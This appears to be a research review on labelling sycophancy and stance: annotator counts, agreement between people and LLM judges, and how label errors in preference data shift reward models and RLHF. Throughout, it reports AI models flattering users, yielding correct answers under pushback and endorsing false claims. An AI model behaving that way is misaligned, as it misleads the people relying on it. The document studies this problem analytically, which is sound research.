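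Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's labels, as Li and colleagues did for SCRum-9, preferably under anonymous identifiers. Researchers and later users can still derive gold labels from these by taking a majority vote, lowering the threshold or applying Dawid-Skene, but nobody can recover individual answers from gold labels alone.

Keeping the distribution of labels is only worthwhile if there are enough annotators to measure it. If 40% of all readers would say that a reply agrees, a majority of five randomly chosen readers would say so about 32% of the time, and another five might easily give the opposite gold label.

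Recent studies suggest that the usual three to five annotators are too few for this purpose. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on a textual entailment dataset with 100 judgments per item, varying how many were used. About ten annotators per item were enough for most of the possible improvement in predicting the distribution of labels, but learning which items people would dispute took 20 to 50 annotators.

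The best number of annotators per item also depends on the measure researchers use to compare AI models. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of labels that could reliably show that one model was better than another. For every dataset, a total of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough on at least one measure, and the designs that needed the fewest labels nearly always had more than ten annotators per item. Measures that use the whole distribution of labels benefited most from extra annotators.

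*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, accounted for the habits that annotators bring to all the items they label. For toxicity, a comparison based on gold-label accuracy seemed to need 500 labels when the researchers ignored those habits, but needed 2,500 when they included them. One annotator per item required the fewest labels in both cases, because a fixed number of labels then covers the most items. For a measure that compares distributions, including the habits raised the best number of annotators per item from 9 to 20.

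None of these studies used stance labels, so their exact numbers may not carry over, but the studies suggest that the number of labels per reply should depend on the project's purpose. A project that only needs to compare the accuracy of two stance classifiers could collect few labels per reply and cover many replies, while one that examines how readers interpret a reply needs at least ten people to read it.

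Zhang and Çöltekin suggest saving money by sending extra annotators only to the items most likely to cause disagreement. A first round of three votes isn't a reliable way to find those items, though. If 40% of readers would mark a reply as agreeing, three annotators would all give the same answer about 28% of the time, and the reply wouldn't reach the larger panel in those cases.

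## Can people tell whether an AI model sided with its user?

People agree closely on whether an AI model adopted a wrong answer its user had stated, but less on whether it validated the user, softened its criticism or accepted the user's account of events. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it sides with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Most evidence on how reliably people can label sycophancy comes from small samples, often labelled by the researchers themselves.

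### Three judgments in one label

To label a response sycophantic, an annotator has to work out what the user thinks and whether the response moves towards that view. Many definitions also require the annotator to decide whether the move was a mistake. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) turn these judgments into a test with three conditions: a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity". This loss can be a less accurate answer, an unexamined premise, a missing correction or more confidence than the evidence allows.

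In one of their examples, a user complains that their advisor is overreacting and asks the model to confirm that an introduction is clear enough for a top conference. One response mentions the introduction's strengths but recommends another check before submission. A second says the advisor is probably too cautious and that the user shouldn't spend much time on revisions. Both are friendly and say something favourable, but only the second is sycophantic under the test, because it expresses confidence that the model has no grounds for.

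Three annotators, two of whom wrote the paper, tried the test on 48 invented conversations. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for the cue, 0.64 for the shift, 0.72 for the harm and 0.67 for the final label. The cue's low score is surprising, since annotators could find the cue by reading the user's message. Part of the reason is that most conversations contained a cue, which lowered the disagreement expected by chance. The published figures imply an expected disagreement of about 0.36 for the cue and 0.45 for the harm. If it had been 0.45 for both, alpha for the cue would have been about 0.57, closing roughly 40% of the gap between the two. The remaining difference is small in absolute terms, since annotators agreed in 116 of 144 comparisons on the cue and 126 on the harm.

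The final label can be more reliable than the cue because a disagreement about the cue often doesn't change the final label. If the response doesn't shift towards the user, the label is *not sycophantic* whether or not the user expressed a view.

Users can reveal their views in ways that an annotator might miss or dispute. Li, Barry and colleagues count leading questions, claims of expertise and unstated assumptions as cues. A political view may show only in the choice of words. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to the same policy questions worded with "undocumented migrants" and with "illegal immigrants".

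The evidence of a user's views may also be spread over weeks of conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. Two models inferred the participants' politics from these histories, and participants judged the inferences at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases for one model and 71% for the other. An outside annotator might do no better, so Jain and colleagues asked the participants to rate how closely political explanations reflected their views. Users know their own views, but they may not notice that an explanation leans their way if it seems fair to them.

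Some users object to a model's answer without proposing another. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval, a benchmark that scripts such objections and records whether the model gives way. In one of them, the user says only that they think the model is wrong. When the researchers added a specific answer to this objection, the share of responses that matched that answer rose by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the test. A model can also abandon a correct answer for a third one that the user never suggested. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, do not count such an answer as sycophantic, though they may still count the reasoning behind it.

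Researchers have several ways to decide whether siding with the user was a mistake. Islam and colleagues use questions with known answers, keep only those that the model answered correctly without pressure, and have the user assert a wrong answer, so siding with the user is always a mistake. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, use posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and other users vote on who was at fault. For most of their labels, they choose posts where voters blamed the author. Li, Barry and colleagues let the annotator decide.

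### Agreement depends on the question

The table shows how well people agreed with each other in five of these studies.

| Study | Question | Annotators | Responses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Is the final answer sycophantic? | three authors | 200 | Fleiss' kappa 0.87 |
| | Is the reasoning sycophantic? | the same three | 200 | Fleiss' kappa 0.87 |
| | Where did the reasoning first give way? (5 options) | pairs of the same three | 60 to 67 | kappa 0.35 to 0.46 |
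| Li, Barry and colleagues | Is the response sycophantic? | two authors, one other person | 48 | alpha 0.67 |
| Klem and Peters | Does it validate the user? | two | 100 | kappa 0.56 |
| | Does it soften criticism or guidance? | the same two | 100 | kappa 0.36 |
| | Does it accept the user's framing? | the same two | 100 | kappa 0.62 |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | What position does it take on a political issue? (5-point scale) | three members of the research team | 200 | mean correlation 0.77 |
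| Gupta and colleagues | Is the answer correct, incorrect or erroneous? | four | 38 | mean kappa 0.63 |

Islam and colleagues made the task about as easy as it can be. Their models read clocks, interpreted pathology images and solved maths problems with diagrams. The annotators saw the correct answer, the user's wrong answer, and the model's reasoning and answer with and without pressure from the user. The labels were also fairly balanced, since roughly a third of the responses were sycophantic. The published figures imply that if one annotator marked the reasoning as sycophantic, another would agree at least 90% of the time. In ToxiChat, a second annotator would have agreed with a label other than *neutral* only about 30% of the time.

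The 0.87 for reasoning is weak evidence that people can recognise sycophantic reasoning when the final answer is sound. Annotators had to distinguish a model that considered the user's claim and rejected it from one that gave way, but the labels for reasoning and answers rarely differed. In the full dataset, which language models labelled, they differed on fewer than 5% of responses from each model tested. An annotator who copied the answer label would have agreed with the others almost as well.

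The same annotators agreed much less often about where the reasoning first went wrong. Their options were the reading of the image, the derivation, an expression of doubt, an acknowledgement of the user's belief, and the commitment to an answer. Pairs of annotators chose the same option for only 55% to 62% of the responses that both had labelled sycophantic. If a model writes, "Looking again, the hour hand could be nearer four, as you say," it is rereading the image, expressing doubt and acknowledging the user's belief in one sentence. Islam and colleagues treat these labels as exploratory.

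Klem and Peters had two annotators label open-ended advice, where there was no known answer to compare with the model's. The annotators marked softened criticism in 26 and 30 of the 100 responses, but both marked the same response only 15 times. Since their totals were so close, different thresholds for marking it can't explain much of the disagreement. The more likely reason is that it is hard to say when tactful advice becomes evasive. Validation and accepted framing were easier to label. By the same calculation as for ToxiChat, a second annotator would confirm a label of validation 83% of the time, compared with 75% for accepted framing and 54% for softened criticism.

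The three people who reached 0.87 were authors of the study, so other annotators working from the same definitions might agree less.

### Empathy without endorsement

Labelers repeatedly disagree about whether a sympathetic response also takes the user's side. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) compared a GPT-4-based judge's labels with manual labels for 500 responses giving advice about personal and moral dilemmas. The labels differed most often on responses that acknowledged the user's feelings without clearly endorsing their account, or that validated part of the account before adding a qualification.

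These disagreements arose even though the judge and the annotators had the same rule, that empathy alone is not sycophancy. To apply it, they first had to decide whether a sentence expressed only empathy. "It makes sense that you're hurt," for example, could mean that the feeling is understandable or that the complaint is justified.

Researchers also disagree about whether empathy should count as sycophancy. Klem and Peters quote a response to a man who was uneasy about his wife's closeness to a male coworker. It told him that his feelings were valid and that it was natural to feel a little jealous or threatened. This counts as *validation* in ELEPHANT, the benchmark they used. Under the rule in *SyPS*, the same words would be sycophantic only if the response also endorsed his view of the situation. The ELEPHANT paper accepts that validation is sometimes appropriate, so a high rate of it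 doesn't by itself show that a model behaved badly.

Two of the conversations written by Li, Barry and colleagues show that warmth is a poor guide to whether a response is sycophantic. In one, a user who is embarrassed about a presentation asks for reassurance and honesty. The model says that the embarrassment makes sense and suggests finding one or two moments to improve. The researchers intended this as an example of support without sycophancy. In the other, a user is sure that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea and asks the model not to offer fake reassurance. The model replies that the user is probably right and should avoid raising the idea again. The researchers intended this response as sycophantic, although it offers no comfort, because it accepts the user's gloomy interpretation without evidence.

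Partial validation raises the same problem as partial agreement between people. If a user complains that a friend was late and defends shouting at him, a model might reply, "He should have been on time, but shouting at him was unfair." Judging each claim separately, as in the endorsement guideline above, would capture both halves.

### Comparing responses instead of judging them

Some researchers avoid asking anyone to identify sycophancy in a single response. Moral endorsement, meaning a model's approval of what the user did, is easiest to label when the model has to give a verdict. Huang, Fu and Ren asked models whether people who had posted on the Reddit forum were in the wrong. The forum had blamed all of these posters, so the researchers counted every verdict in a poster's favour as sycophantic. They acknowledge that such a verdict might instead reflect the model's independent judgment,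 since the forum's view isn't a moral fact.

Klem and Peters rely less on the forum being right. They gave models two versions of the same conflict, one from each person's point of view, and counted a pair as sycophantic if the model cleared the narrator both times. A model that did this had sided with both people, regardless of who was at fault. The method needs no annotators, and they could use 18,984 of their 19,000 pairs.

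But a model can clear both narrators for other reasons. A model that chose its verdicts at random with even odds would clear both in a quarter of the pairs, and one that never blamed anybody would clear both in all of them. When Klem and Peters used the models through the API with default settings, the rate of clearing both narrators ranged from 11% for Gemini to 82% for DeepSeek. Asking about the same conflicts from a bystander's point of view would help show how much of a high rate comes from general leniency.

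Macmillan-Scott and colleagues made a similar comparison for politics. They worded questions to suit opposite sides and compared the positions that models took in response. The models either chose a position on a five-point scale or wrote an answer, whose position three other language models scored. This method doesn't require anyone to identify the user's view or decide whether a response sided with it. On average, changing only the politically loaded terms changed the score by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, in the direction the wording suggested.

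With this method, annotators label a response's stance towards a named topic, which they can usually do more reliably than judge whether the response sided with the user. But the method can't show whether a particular response in an ordinary conversation was sycophantic, because nobody knows what the model would have told a user with the opposite view.

### How good are LLM judges?

Studies of sycophancy can involve tens of thousands of responses, so researchers often use a language model, called an LLM judge, to label most of them in place of human annotators. They usually check the judge's labels against a small set of human labels. The table gives Cohen's kappa for these checks.

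| Study | Label | Between people | Judge and individuals | Judge and combined human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | sycophantic answer | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.94 |
| | sycophantic reasoning | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.92 | 0.93 |
| | where the reasoning gave way | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Klem and Peters | validation | 0.56 | 0.26 and 0.27 | 0.35 |
| | softened criticism | 0.36 | 0.34 and 0.22 | 0.38 |
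| | accepted framing | 0.62 | 0.30 and 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Gupta and colleagues | correctness | 0.63 (mean) | not reported | 0.70 |

Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority label to the agreement between individual annotators makes the judge look better than it is, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than one person does. Suppose two labels are equally common and four annotators each label 90% of responses correctly, with independent mistakes. Kappa between any two annotators would be 0.64. Excluding ties, the majority label of all four would be right more than 99% of the time, so a judge no better than one annotator would have a kappa of about 0.79 with it.

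Gupta and colleagues report a kappa of 0.63 between annotators and 0.70 between the judge and the majority, and conclude that the judge matches people at least as well as people match each other. By the rough standard above, the judge was slightly less accurate than a typical annotator, though 35 responses are too few to be sure. They also report a kappa of 0.93 on responses that all the annotators labelled the same way, but those are probably the easy ones.

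A fairer test is whether the judge agrees with each person at least as much as people agree with each other. Islam and colleagues used three recent models voting together, which passed this test on both yes-or-no labels. Klem and Peters used a 2024 version of GPT-4o, which failed it for both people on all three labels. Advice is harder to judge than answers to factual questions, but the older judge may also explain part of the difference.

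When annotators agree poorly with each other, comparing a judge with their labels can't show that the judge is accurate. A judge could score well by making the same mistakes. If two annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, a perfect judge's kappa with either of them would be about the square root of their kappa with each other. That would be about 0.6 to 0.7 for the point where reasoning gave way and about 0.6 for softened criticism. GPT-4o reached only 0.34 and 0.22 for softened criticism, so inconsistent human labels don't fully explain its low scores.

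Huang, Fu and Ren report 86.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.73 between their judge and the manual labels. They give no figure for agreement between people, so we can't tell how many of the mismatches were the judge's mistakes. They also excluded the 7.2% of cases marked *unclear*. Counting those as mismatches would lower agreement to about 80%.

### Errors in one direction

GPT-4o, used as the judge, marked all three behaviours more often than people did. Klem and Peters' two annotators agreed about framing on 83 responses. They found that the model had accepted the user's framing in 25 of these, while the judge found it in 43. The published rates imply that both annotators rejected 24 of the judge's 43 labels, while the judge missed only six cases that both had marked. For softened criticism, the annotators rejected 17 of the judge's 29 labels, and the judge missed three cases. The study's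 main results depend on this judge. It found that ChatGPT's consumer version accepted the user's framing in about 93% of responses, which is probably far more than people would have found.

The judge used by Gupta and colleagues also tended to err in one direction. It differed from the majority on about six responses, almost always by marking as incorrect an answer that people had marked correct. The researchers argue that such errors largely cancel out because their results are differences between two versions of a prompt. The errors largely cancel only if the judge makes them equally often for both versions, and eight responses per version are too few to check this.

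Islam and colleagues show how a judge's errors can differ from one model to another. Three judges separately labelled the same responses. Gemini 3 Flash found sycophantic reasoning in 70% of responses from GPT-5.4 Mini and 31% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the other two judges averaged 42.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 46% for Claude. Gemini's labels would make GPT-5.4 Mini look more than twice as sycophantic as Claude, while the other judges' labels would make Claude look slightly more sycophantic. The researchers reduced the effect of this difference by using Gemini only when the other two disagreed, and its vote settled 8% of the reasoning labels in single-turn tests.

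### Judges that agree with each other

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared their three LLM judges with three people on the same 200 written responses. The average correlation was 0.79 between pairs of judges and 0.77 between pairs of people. These figures are not kappas and don't measure exact agreement. Two annotators would have a correlation of 1 even if one always scored a point higher than the other. One of the three people agreed noticeably less with the other two and gave more scores near the middle. The researchers suggest that this person chose *neutral* when a model hedged.

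The judges' combined scores correlated at 0.85 with the combined human scores, and the two fell on the same side of the issue for 80.5% of responses. The Spearman-Brown formula suggests the correlation would have been about 0.91 if judges and people were measuring exactly the same thing. The judges seem to share a slightly different idea from people of where a response stands, which can't be detected by checking whether the judges agree with each other.

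The human check compared the judges with people only on responses from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. On those models' responses, pairs of judges chose the same category (for, neutral or against) 70% to 78% of the time. They agreed only 40% to 58% of the time on responses from three closed models, which the human check left out.

The choice of judge affects some statistics more than others. The average shift in a model's position hardly changed when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used one judge instead of all three. But they also measured how often a change of terms made an open-weight model switch sides in its written answers, and that rate was about 8% with either of two judges and 20.5% with the third.

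### Is keyword matching enough?

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, are more optimistic about how easily stance can be labelled. They had 13 small models play characters who ranged from confrontational to accommodating. A user stated an opinion and asked for agreement, and a program used keywords and patterns to sort each reply into *agree*, *disagree* or *partial*. There were more than 17 million replies, too many for people to label them all. The researchers also argue that stance is "relatively unambiguous" compared with judgments of quality, and they checked the program against manual labels.

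The argument is more plausible for their prompts than for ordinary conversations, because the user's opinion is explicit and a reply that begins "I disagree" is easy to classify. The near-perfect agreement on answers in the study by Islam and colleagues also shows that people can reliably label a model's position when it is stated plainly.

Open-ended replies are often harder to classify. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, judges who read whole responses disagreed about the category of at least a fifth of them. Keywords are a cruder guide, because a reply can open with a phrase that usually signals agreement and then reject the user's conclusion, as in "You're right to be worried, but the evidence points the other way."

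These mistakes could be especially misleading in a study of agreeable characters. Shah and colleagues found that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of the 13 models, with correlations as high as 0.87. But a warm character is likely to use friendly phrases even when it disagrees. If the program counted those phrases as agreement, that error alone would produce some of the correlation. To rule this out, a manual check would have to compare the program's errors on warm characters with its errors on hostile ones.

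## What do label errors do to reward models?

Random errors in annotators' choices weaken the preferences a reward model learns, while systematic errors can reverse them. Developers train a reward model on human judgments so that it can score responses, then use the scores to train another model. In the datasets researchers have examined, annotators slightly favour responses that agree with the user. No study has traced mistakes in human stance labels through a reward model to the behaviour of a model trained with it.

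### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators usually see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model then learns scores that would explain their choices, typically using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that an annotator prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

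Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that the model should learn from a given split:

reward gap = ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)

If 90% of annotators prefer A, the reward gap is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

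Relational judgments can enter this process directly. An annotator might record whether a response follows the instruction or endorses the user's false claim, and developers can reward the first and penalize the second. They also enter indirectly when an annotator records only which response is better but chose it partly because it took the user's side. If an annotator mistakes disagreement with a claim for hostility towards the person who made it, and so chooses the other response, the dataset will include the choice but not the misreading behind it.

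### Random errors

Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer A, but careless mistakes flip 20% of all choices at random. The observed preference for A is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher, and it would do so at any flip rate below 50%. The cost is partly in data. With 20% of choices flipped, telling a weak preference apart from an even split takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

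Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. In an experiment from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses. Accuracy was still 75.7% when half the training labels were random, and fell to about chance only when all were.

Random errors can nevertheless reverse a preference if they affect one quality more than another. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a correct response to an incorrect one in the same tone, and 80% prefer a warm response to an equally correct cold one. The reward gaps are 2.20 and 1.39. If the reward model adds them up, a cold, correct response beats a warm, incorrect one by 0.81. Now suppose annotators judge warmth without error but mislabel 20% of the correctness comparisons. The gap for correctness falls to 1.05, and the warm, incorrect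 response wins by 0.34. This could easily happen with sycophancy, because anyone can recognise a friendly tone, but an annotator has to know the facts to notice that a response endorsed a false claim.

### Systematic errors

Suppose that 60% of annotators truly prefer a correct response that contradicts the user to one that repeats the user's mistake. If 30% of them switch because the contradiction reads as hostile, and nobody switches the other way, the observed preference for the correct response is

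0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The reward gap falls from +0.41 to −0.32, so the reward model learns to score the incorrect response higher. Collecting more comparisons only gives a more precise estimate of the 42% rate at which annotators choose the correct response. Majority voting makes the labels worse, since a majority of five annotators would choose the correct response only 35% of the time.

A narrow preference is easy to reverse. If 60% of annotators prefer the correct response, only one in six of them has to switch to tie the vote. If 90% prefer it, 44% of them would have to switch.

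Training can then turn a small reward gap into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher β means that training pushes harder towards high rewards. The table applies this formula, with β = 5, to a model that agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time before training. It assumes that all agreeing responses get one reward and all corrections another.

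| What the choices contain | Observed preference for the correction | Reward gap | Model agrees with the mistake after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| true preferences | 60% | +0.41 | 3% |
| 20% flipped at random | 56% | +0.24 | 7% |
| 30% of those who prefer the correction switch | 42% | −0.32 | 56% |

With weaker training (β = 1), the last figure would be 26%. Real scores also vary within each kind of response. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can make agreement more common under strong training, even if corrections score higher on average.

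### How consistent are preference labels?

A flip rate of 20% is realistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person had a stable preference and each choice had an independent 20% chance of being flipped, their two choices would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The match rate was 73.9% where people had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, which by the same calculation correspond to flip rates of about 15% and 29%. Some of the mismatches may have been changes to "about the same" instead of reversals, and ten people is a small sample.

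In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people recheck 100 randomly selected labels from HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. The reviewers judged 69 correct, 13 wrong and 18 too close to call.

Agreement between different people varies across projects. It was nearly 80% on 300 prompts in *TaP* (2025), which gives 60% to 75% as the usual range. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual answers behind two larger datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which counts strong disagreements more heavily than slight ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers filtered out pairs on which all the preferences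 were slight.

Most of these disagreements did not look like mistakes. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded why annotators might have differed, often giving more than one reason per pair.

| Possible reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| format | 20% | 32% |
| unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
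| technical level | 10% | 10% |
| two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| safety | 16% | 0% |
| errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Two rarer categories concern what the model can do and whether it should comply. None of the ten categories covers siding with the user, so the analysis can't show how often annotators disagree about it. The closest example is a pair of refusals to a question about why Latinos are privileged. One said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other corrected the assumption in the question. Annotators had to decide whether the user needed correcting, but the pair is classified under refusals.

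Standard reward models also hide disagreement between annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 labels to predict scores from 1 to 5. On average, its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better, and by 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses. The scores therefore gave the training process little sign of which pairs were disputed.

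Consistent labels can still be invalid, as can labels that annotators agree on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Retesting each annotator would miss this difference, and would also miss annotators who reliably read contradiction as hostility. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority label changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the choice of annotators can matter, but not which set of labels was better.

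### Do annotators favour responses that agree with the user?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature affected annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response annotators chose, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 if the two responses were otherwise equally likely to be chosen.

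The same researchers wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and compared truthful responses with persuasive ones that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 model, scored the agreeing response higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The test heavily favored the agreeing responses, because the researchers had used a related reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts for each one, while the corrections contained no explanation. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing responses, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

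Agreement is often the right response, so a general preference for it doesn't prove that annotators reward sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates valid user claims from invalid ones. An LLM judge assessed each claim and rated how much each response agreed with it. In the table, "gap" is how much more often annotators preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

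| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | crowdworkers in the role of users | real users | annotators in five countries |
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
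| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is harmless because it concerns valid claims. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is harder to justify. None of these gaps are adjusted for other differences between responses, so some agreeable responses may have won for other reasons.

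Annotators may care more about being comforted than about being told they are right. *ELEPHANT* (2025) analysed 1,404 requests for personal advice and found that preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether users prefer sycophantic chatbots. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy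 and Decisions* (2026), however, participants if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the standard version. The standard version may already have been about as agreeable as people wanted.

### Does it matter whether the annotator agrees with the user?

An annotator could choose a response that agrees with the user because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason matters. If it does, reward models should become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and chooses between the responses, but the researchers did not test this.

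Results from Chatbot Arena, where voters judge responses to their own prompts, give the conjecture some support. The preference for agreement was much stronger there than in the other two datasets on invalid moral claims, but slightly weaker than in HH-RLHF on contested factual claims (+7.8 against +9.8). This is weak evidence because the datasets also contain different prompts and responses from different models.

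*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest direct test. In the study, 7,434 Americans gave their positions on political issues, and each rated four AI responses to questions taken from Reddit. Some responses argued one side and others gave a paragraph to each. Approval was less than 10% lower for balanced responses than for responses that took the participant's own side. Participants' views therefore had a modest effect on approval, but they could have a larger effect on a choice between two responses. A comparison records only which response was preferred, so if most people rated the response on their own side slightly higher, it would win most of the time.

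That result is about whether annotators agree with the response, not whether they agree with the user. The dataset could help separate the two because its questions lean for, against or neither. Researchers could compare how annotators on each side rate a response that contradicts a user they agree with and one that contradicts a user they don't.

### Does preference training make models sycophantic?

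Some reward models score sycophantic responses too highly. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others.

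This confirms that optimising a tilted reward changes behaviour in the expected direction, but the way the prompts were divided nearly guaranteed that result. It doesn't show where the tilt came from. A reward model could score a false answer above a correct one because annotators rewarded agreement, or because the model can't identify the correct one.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when sycophancy appears during training. They tested saved versions of three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) on three benchmarks, for nine comparisons in total. Sycophancy was already well established after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training raised it in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Across all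 nine, sycophancy rose by an average of about 0.3 points.

These results are good evidence that preference training isn't always the main cause of sycophancy, but they don't rule out a role for human preferences. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example responses used in fine-tuning, and could have passed on a tendency to agree. They also found that in all three model families, the chosen responses in the preference data were slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as measured by the models' internal activity. Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed evidence for Claude 2. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when it began.

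The experiment by Min and colleagues comes closest to measuring what stance errors do. They flipped 4.17% of 15,000 choices so that the more sycophantic response was labeled as preferred, then trained a reward model on the result. To find the flipped choices, they estimated how much each choice increased the reward model's errors on 171 trusted comparisons, in which the better response was helpful and not sycophantic. Reversing the choices that seemed most harmful significantly improved accuracy on those comparisons. The researchers did not train a chatbot with either reward model. Measuring how stance errors affect chatbots would mean training them with reward models built from data with several known rates of stance error, then comparing how often the finished chatbots endorsed false claims.

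### Which remedies work?

Noise-robust training corrects for flipped choices, but only if they are random. *Robust DPO*, as described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assumes a known flip rate ε and replaces the usual training loss with

((1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

This estimates the true preference as (observed preference − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε). In the first example, (0.74 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 recovers the true 90%. At a flip rate of 50%, the choices contain no information about the true preference, and the formula divides by zero.

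The same correction increases the error in the systematic example. A developer who saw the 42% preference and assumed 20% random flips would estimate the true preference at 37%, when it is 60%. The reward gap would move from −0.32 to −0.55. Tests with random flips can't reveal this problem. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), for example, reports a test on images of handwritten digits with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped at random.

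Modelling disagreement helps to find pairs of responses that annotators dispute. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both the average and the spread of scores for each response. Given one pair that strongly divided annotators and one that didn't, these models picked out the divisive pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models did so 46% and 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The new models predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as the ordinary ones. Developers could send the disputed pairs to more annotators or leave them out of training, but a wide spread of scores doesn't show whether one side misread the response.

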